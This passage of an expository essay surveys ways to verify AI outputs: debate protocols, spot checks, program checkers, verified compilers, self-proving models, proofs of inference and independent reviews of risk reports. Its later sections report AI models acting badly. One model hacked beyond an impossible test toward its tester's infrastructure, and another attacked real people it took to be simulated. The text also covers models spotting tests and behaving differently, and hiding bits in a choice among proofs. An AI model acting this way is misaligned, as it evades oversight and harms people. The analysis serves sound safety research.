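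An argument that needs all ten of its parts has ρ = 10. Even if all ten are true, a dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. His claim implies that the conclusion is false, but his estimate for each part is off by only 0.1. The honest Bob gave the same numbers against the obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical claims, where every step tends to matter, and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

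Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With six rounds and ten parts per round, a Bob who picks parts at random in an ordinary recursive debate finds a single flaw about once in a million debates. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs about 4⁶ = 4,096 debates to give a useful signal. But Bob may have to be very large, because the bound on his size includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ for q parts per round, which is about 16,000 for four parts and ten billion for ten.

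This guarantee is weaker than classical soundness in two ways. First, the theorem matches Bob to a particular Alice, so a new Alice may need a new Bob. The proof constructs Bob using the correct answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him. Second, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their results are average-case. The bound on Alice's reward is an average over questions from one distribution, so an Alice who lies only about rare questions could lose very little reward.

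An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### One prover and a spot check

Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) avoid the need for an honest opponent by restricting which computations they consider. The impossibility result concerns computations that a single wrong answer can overturn, while theirs are *ε-robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition also accounts for how a change affects the later questions.

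Their simplest protocol is an argument. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question with its answer. It commits to the list with a short hash and proves, using Kilian's method, that the computation accepts if the listed answers are right. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover open them, and asks people the same questions.

Suppose ε is 1%, so the verifier checks 200 answers. If more than 1% of the listed answers differ from what people would say, the chance that all 200 checks miss the difference is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking 1,400 answers brings that chance below one in a million. If at most 1% differ, the result is still right because the computation is robust. The number of checks is the same whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million.

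Chen and colleagues also give versions without cryptography, which are sound against every prover. If no question depends on earlier answers, the claim x fixes the whole list of questions. The prover can then use an ordinary interactive proof to show that it has revealed the right questions, and the verifier can ask people for the answers.

If later questions do depend on earlier answers, a prover that is allowed some wrong answers can choose among many slightly different lists of answers. To prevent this, it must send a *checksum* of its answers at the start. Suppose the list may contain at most one error. The prover sends the sum of the entries and the sum of the entries each multiplied by its position, both modulo a large prime. Two permitted lists can differ from each other in at most two places, and any change in one or two places alters at least one of the sums. Only one permitted list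 therefore fits the checksum, so the prover can't switch to another later. Each additional allowed error adds two more numbers to the checksum.

| Setting | Sound against | Soundness error | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of earlier answers | Every prover | 2^−σ | About σ/ε |
| Robust, d successive levels of questions | Every prover | 2^−σ | About σd/ε |
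| Robust, using a hash | Provers with limited computing power | At most 1/2 | 2/ε |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Provers with limited computing power | Negligible | 1 |

In the versions without cryptography, people answer few questions but the verifier's computer does more work. If the list has 10 million entries and 1% of them may be wrong, the checksum alone has about 200,000 numbers for each level of questions.

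The method in the last row uses the same property of polynomials as sum-check, so checking one random point is enough. It could apply to a database, which a computer can encode as a polynomial. But the verifier needs a reliable value of that polynomial at a point that corresponds to no entry, so a trusted party has to compute it, and people can't answer questions about such a point.

The contract example does not meet the robustness condition. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but they leave a formal account for future work. Repeating questions does not make the contract robust. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 300 clauses, giving 1,500 answers. Three wrong answers about one bad clause can hide it, so the result is safe against only two arbitrary changes,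 or 0.13% of the answers. The verifier would have to check roughly all 1,500 answers. Redundancy helps when a conclusion has several independent lines of support, so that no small group of answers can overturn it.

Without robustness, a spot check can still establish a weaker claim, for example that a reader would object to at most about 1% of the passages in a long document. That might be good enough for a summary, but it isn't for a contract.

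### When people's answers are wrong

All these protocols treat the oracle's answers as the standard of truth. If the lawyer wrongly approves a clause, the contract counts as acceptable by definition, and a proof that it is acceptable does not violate any theorem. The error counts toward t, the probability that the formal claim is true when the intended one is false. Asking more raters reduces random disagreement but not the mistakes that most of them share, as with panels of model judges.

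Suppose that people all make the same mistakes on 1% of questions, and that a fixed procedure asks 10,000 questions chosen without regard to these mistakes. About 100 answers will be wrong. If the conclusion would still hold with 2% of answers wrong, the prover can falsify another 1% without changing the result, and a spot check can enforce that limit. The assumption that errors are few is reasonable here.

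It is much less reasonable when the prover influences the questions. In the version of doubly-efficient debate for open-ended problems, Alice proposes the solution and writes the argument for it. She can look for an argument whose only false step is one that people wrongly accept. Bob may find that step and challenge it, but the raters approve it and Alice wins. Even if people are right about 99% of questions, this false claim passes every time. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes as a remedy for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, but a majority vote doesn't help here because the voters share the mistake.

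A dishonest Bob can use the same weakness against true claims. Suppose an honest argument has 300 steps, and people wrongly reject one correct step in a hundred, scattered at random. The argument then has a 95% chance of containing at least one such step. A random check would fail only 1% of the time, but Bob chooses which step to check. His choice allows debate to expose a single flaw in a long argument, but it also allows him to find a correct step that people will reject. An honest Alice could defend herself by avoiding steps that people misjudge, if she knew which they were.

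In the single-prover protocols, the program fixes how to choose the questions, which limits this kind of steering. But if later questions depend on earlier answers, a few false early answers can lead to questions that people find much harder. The definition of robustness accounts for this change in questions but still treats the human answers as correct. Zhang and colleagues also account for the change, by requiring the error bound on each check to hold after every possible conversation. Nobody has such a bound for human judgement in general. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list oracles that are wrong on some questions as an open problem, and the paper on prover-estimator debate leaves systematic human errors to future protocols.

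### What debate experiments have found

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows both the benefit of an opponent and the effect of a judge's shared mistakes. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, was right on 59.4% of test images when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit it had to name in advance. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, but on only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit.

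The judge's errors on random pixels were spread over many digits, but the successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't show a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. Because the successful lies were concentrated where the judge and the rules made them hard to refute, a liar who could also choose the image would win far more than 11% of the time.

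Experiments with debates in ordinary language have had mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not help judges answer questions about short stories. A 2023 study used questions from the same collection and found that debate did help. The researchers thought their result differed because their judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters and could continue until they were ready to decide. A third study found that both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. The 2024 paper reports that judges were more accurate after the debaters had trained against each other, a setup closer to what the theory requires.

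Zhang and colleagues summarise a related comparison from 2023 and 2024. Judges were less accurate when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time than when two models argued for opposing answers. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the single model had obscured the relevant evidence, a kind of deception that an opponent can expose.

Every protocol in this section eventually depends on a person judging the last, isolated step, but the assumption that people can do this reliably has less support. Zhang and colleagues also describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020 in which each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

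All these language experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and measured average accuracy on questions with known answers. Their better results are evidence that an opponent often helps a judge who lacks information. A test of the worst-case assumption would have to give a debater time to search for questions that people consistently get wrong, then measure how often an honest opponent still wins on them.

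## Is it better to check the output or to trust the system that produced it?

Every form of debate ends with a person judging one last step, and for some questions nobody can judge it reliably. People then have to trust the source, much as programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. Software engineers have long used both approaches, writing programs that check each output and proving that the program producing the outputs is correct.

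### Programs that check other programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined *program checkers* in 1989. A checker receives a program P, an input and P's answer, and it may run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If P's answer to this input is wrong, the checker must reject with high probability, whatever program P is. The checker must also do less work than it takes to compute the answer, so it can't be a second copy of P. Freivalds' test meets this definition.

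Another of their checkers uses P as the prover in the protocol with the shuffled networks. If P wrongly reports that two networks differ in more than their labels, the checker runs P on shuffled copies to find out which network each one came from, and P's response is wrong half the time. After 20 repetitions, the checker has less than a one in a million chance of missing the mistake.

Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues, in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), recommend writing programs whose answers are easy to check. A certifying algorithm returns a *witness* with each answer, like the integers u and v in the divisor example. A program that decides whether two colours are enough for a network can return a valid colouring if they are, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of points, for which two colours are never enough. The user needs to trust only the short program that checks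 the witness.

Witnesses are useful only if checking them takes less work than redoing the computation. For matrix problems, *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires the verifier to be faster than any known algorithm for solving the problem. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes a division of labour in which a computer algebra system does a complex calculation and a proof assistant then checks only the certificate.

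George Necula's *proof-carrying code* (1997) extends the idea to programs from strangers. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a network filter may read only the message it is filtering. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and a small checker on the receiver's machine verifies the proof once before the program runs. The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. But the proof covers only the policy, so a filter that discards every message could pass.

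In *translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, a separate program called a validator runs after each compilation and tries to prove that the machine code does the same thing as the source code. If the proof attempt fails, the user doesn't know whether the compiler made a mistake or the validator couldn't find a proof that exists.

### A compiler with a proof

Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program allows. The proof covers every program that CompCert compiles, so users don't have to check individual outputs.

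Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr compared proved and tested compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for disagreements in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others. Some of these compilers had huge numbers of users, but those users had mostly compiled programs written by people.

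Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. They found none in the middle stages, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer make the development version generate wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented bugs. It also shows that the place to look for bugs in verified software is the parts the proof doesn't cover.

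CompCert's developers also used output checking where it was easier. For example, in the stage that decides which variables go in the processor's few fast storage slots, an unproved program proposes an assignment and a proved checker accepts or rejects it.

| Method | What the user relies on | When checking happens | Effect of a bug in the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checker | The checker | Every answer | Probable rejection of a wrong answer |
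| Certifying algorithm | The witness checker | Every answer | Rejection of a wrong answer |
| Proof-carrying code | The proof checker and the policy | Once per program | Rejection of code that breaks the policy |
| Translation validation | The validator | Every compilation | Rejection of a wrong translation |
| Verified compiler | The proof and its assumptions | Once per compiler version | Possible wrong code, if the bug is outside the proof |

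Proving that a system is correct takes more work at the start, but its outputs then need no individual checks. The proof requires an exact definition of correct behaviour for every input and a program simple enough to reason about. A language model that answers arbitrary questions meets neither requirement, but it can supply proofs for those of its answers that have an exact definition of correctness.

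### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues' self-proving models are certifying algorithms that a network learns from data. Their conference paper, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), contrasts the worst-case guarantee of the hand-written verifier with the average-case guarantee of the model. The latter is the model's *verifiability* score, the share of questions for which it gives an answer and proves it.

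Amit and colleagues propose two ways to raise that score. In *transcript learning*, the model trains on records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. This works well when an ordinary algorithm can play the honest prover, as it can for greatest common divisors. They prove that a number of training steps proportional to the square of the proof's length is enough. But the theorem assumes that the model's success rate is a concave function of its weights, with no local peaks where training could get stuck, and real networks don't satisfy that.

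The other method is reinforcement learning with the verifier's verdict as the reward. It needs no transcripts, but the verifier returns only one bit at the end of the conversation, so a model that never convinces the verifier has nothing to learn from. Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcripts and switching to reinforcement learning once the model sometimes succeeds. Reinforcement learning against a language-model judge often rewarded blank answers and stock phrases. A verifier for divisors accepts no false proofs, so developers can train against it for as long as they like.

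Even the best network in the divisor experiment, which was right 98.6% of the time, proved only 96.7% of its answers. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer fails the check should ask again or find a better model. Asking again is safe here because the verifier will reject a wrong divisor however many times the user asks. The user could also run Euclid's algorithm, which solves the same problem, so an unproved answer causes only a short delay.

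This isn't true of every application. If a car's steering program can't prove that its next move is safe, the car still has to do something. A user can safely reject an unproved answer only if there is a safe fallback, such as an older program or a way to stop.

### A proof about an average

An interactive proof can also be about a model's average accuracy. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced this idea as *PAC verification* in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee from learning theory. A prover claims that a trained rule is nearly as accurate as any rule of its type could be. The verifier has its own labelled examples, but too few to learn a good rule.

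It is easy to measure a rule's error rate with fresh examples, but harder to establish that no other rule would do much better. Suppose a hospital uses a blood reading to decide whether patients are ill, and a company offers a rule that classifies patients as ill if their reading is 50 or more. The company says that 10% of all patients are ill but have readings below 50, and another 10% are healthy but have readings of 50 or more, so the rule is wrong for 20% of patients.

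These two figures also limit how accurate any other cutoff can be. A higher cutoff still misses all the ill patients below 50, and a lower one is still wrong for all the healthy patients at 50 or above. Any cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 10% of patients, and the company's rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best one. The hospital can check each figure to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, using about 900 of its own patients. The company has to name the cutoff before the hospital draws its sample, so skill and computing power don't help it get false figures past this check.

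For a single cutoff, the hospital could have learned a good rule itself. Verification needs fewer examples than learning when there are many cutoffs, such as a different one for each of d groups of patients. The 2021 paper proves that learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d, while verifying one to within a factor of about two takes roughly √d. This is possible because testing a full description that somebody else supplies takes less data than working it out. The paper also gives a type of rule for which verification needs almost as many examples as learning.

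PAC verification is sound against every prover, but it only establishes a claim about a rule's average performance, so a patient with a reading of 49 does not learn whether the rule is right for them. Amit and colleagues draw the same contrast with their own models, which prove that individual answers are correct.

### Proof of which model answered

Even an accurate average is useless if a different model answered. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user currently has no way to check which model did. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might change the text on its way to the user, and the reply could still look competent. In a *proof of inference*, the provider commits to a model's weights and then proves that each reply came from them.

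Anthropic and several universities and companies built a prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) takes up about 19 megabytes, and a client can check it in 21 seconds on a single processor thread. The provider needs roughly 72 times as much graphics-processor time as it would to run the model without proofs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. That is too much for most uses, but an auditor might accept it for a random sample of replies.

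FlashProve uses an argument, so its soundness holds against provers with limited computing power. Its developers proved soundness in Lean and wrote two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow reference version in Lean. They don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with the intended ones by hand. The prover program is not formally verified. This doesn't threaten soundness, which has to hold even if the prover is malicious, but a bug in the prover could make it fail on honest replies or leak information that the proof is supposed to hide.

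A proof of inference would be just as valid for a false reply, but it can make other evidence more useful. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a system that proves a model's score on a test and lets users challenge the provider to show that the model they are using has the same weights. *VRMaaS* (2026) applies similar proofs to reward models, so that a company selling scores can't secretly substitute a cheaper scorer. In both cases, the user can be confident about which model produced the number but still has to decide what it means. Hammond and Adam-Day mention a related *proof of learning*, which certifies that a model came from particular data and training settings.

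### What a check on the output leaves open

Many useful claims have no proof that anyone could check, such as a doctor's prognosis, a forecast of next year's sales, or the claim that a program has no hidden flaw of a kind nobody has described.

Checking an output also does not show what else the system did while producing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran a test of hacking skills that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service, trying to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. It did no damage, but a program that checked only the final answer would have recorded an ordinary failure. Proof-carrying code can address such behaviour only if someone anticipates it and covers it in the policy. Even a valid proof can carry extra information, because a prover that can choose among 1,024 equally valid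 proofs can use the choice to send ten bits to anyone who knows the encoding.

The system can also mislead people by choosing which true claims to present. Suppose a system analyses a useless drug in 40 groups of patients and looks for effects that would arise by chance only 5% of the time. It will find about two. If it reports only those two, with a proof that it did each calculation correctly, every claim passes and the reader gets the wrong idea about the drug. The reader can prevent this by fixing the question in advance, or by requiring the system to commit to a full list of analyses before it sees the data. Whether the list is complete then becomes another claim to check. But a person who asks an open question, such as what they should know about this drug, relies on the system's judgement about what matters.

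### Evidence about a system

Users who can't check every output need other evidence that a system is trustworthy, and the simplest kind is a track record. If failures are independent and equally likely on every task, it takes about three million tasks without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks. Few systems have a record that long under constant conditions, and developers replace AI models every few months. An earlier model's record helps only to the extent that the new model resembles it.

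Developers also publish arguments that combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It argues that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, based on the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. The report rates each kind of evidence as making severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

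Four such arguments are better than one if they could fail for different reasons. But if a model could hide its goals well enough to pass the tests, earlier models might have hidden theirs too, and the good experience with them would be misleading for the same reason. The arguments could then all fail together, like the nine judges who all accept the same false claims.

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.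 Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and training, and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

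Both reviews are useful, since independent experts with access to more information might have disagreed with the company's conclusion. But two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas two correct proof checkers with the same rules must return the same verdict on a proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

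### Systems that recognise tests

Tests are evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's ability to tell tests from real use and change its behaviour to suit. A model could behave well in every test because it is trustworthy or because it recognises tests.

The ability is now common. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's pre-release tests of leading models, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

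A developer who runs 460 independent tests and sees no bad behaviour can normally conclude with 99% confidence that the rate of bad behaviour is below 1%. But if the model recognises 96% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 18 of them are informative. The developer can then conclude, with the same confidence, only that the rate among tasks the model doesn't recognise as tests is below about 23%.

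This is a pessimistic reading of the 96%. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and a model with the same suspicion in real use may behave the same way there. How much the suspicion changes behaviour matters more, and there is much less evidence about that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examine the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

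Some experiments suggest that test awareness can make a model look better behaved than it is. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing a model's mentions that it may be in a test from its reasoning, after which its covert behaviour increased. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

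Models can also mistake real use for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates an incident in July, when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the hacking test it was taking. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because a trustworthy model and one that is trying to pass the test would both behave well.

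Checking each output avoids this problem because the check happens during real use. The sum-check verifier tests the prover every time, and a prover that can detect the test gains no advantage. A user who relies on evidence about the system needs it to behave the same way when nobody is checking, which tests can't easily show.

### The case for trust where no verifier exists

Refusing to use anything unproved has drawbacks too. Suppose a clinic's diagnostic system is right for 95% of patients, the available doctors are right for 85%, the system's mistakes are no worse than the doctors', and nobody can check a diagnosis in time to act on it. The patient should prefer the system, even though no one can promise that their own diagnosis is correct. The average is a sensible guide here because the patients come from the same population as the test cases and nobody is choosing cases to make the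 system fail. A soundness theorem would be welcome, but the patient doesn't need one to make a good decision.

Trust in a system also covers things that output checks miss. A reliable adviser mentions the side effect that the patient didn't ask about, and reports the 38 failed analyses along with the two successes. A verifier that reads one claim at a time cannot ensure this kind of disclosure. Good enough evidence that a system is honest would apply to open questions and actions as well as to answers.

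Evidence that a system lacks some dangerous ability is stronger than evidence about its motives. A model that can't plan a cyberattack won't carry one out, whatever its goals are. METR relied mainly on this argument in October. The argument depends on the model trying its best in tests of ability, which is why Anthropic first argues in its report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also gets weaker as models become more capable.

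Auditing real work partly avoids the problem that a system may recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a developer picks 1% of a system's real outputs at random and has experts examine each one at length. The system can't behave well only on the audited tasks, because the developer chooses them after it has done the work. If it has done 500 bad pieces of work and the experts always recognise bad work, the chance that none of it appears in the sample is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. As in an interactive proof, the prover commits before the verifier makes its random choice.

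But a single bad output escapes the audit 99% of the time, and an audit that finds it may come too late. Random audits are therefore good evidence about a system that does many small tasks, such as answering customers' questions, but poor protection if one action could do irreversible damage. For such actions, the developer has to find something that can be checked beforehand or keep the system from taking them alone.
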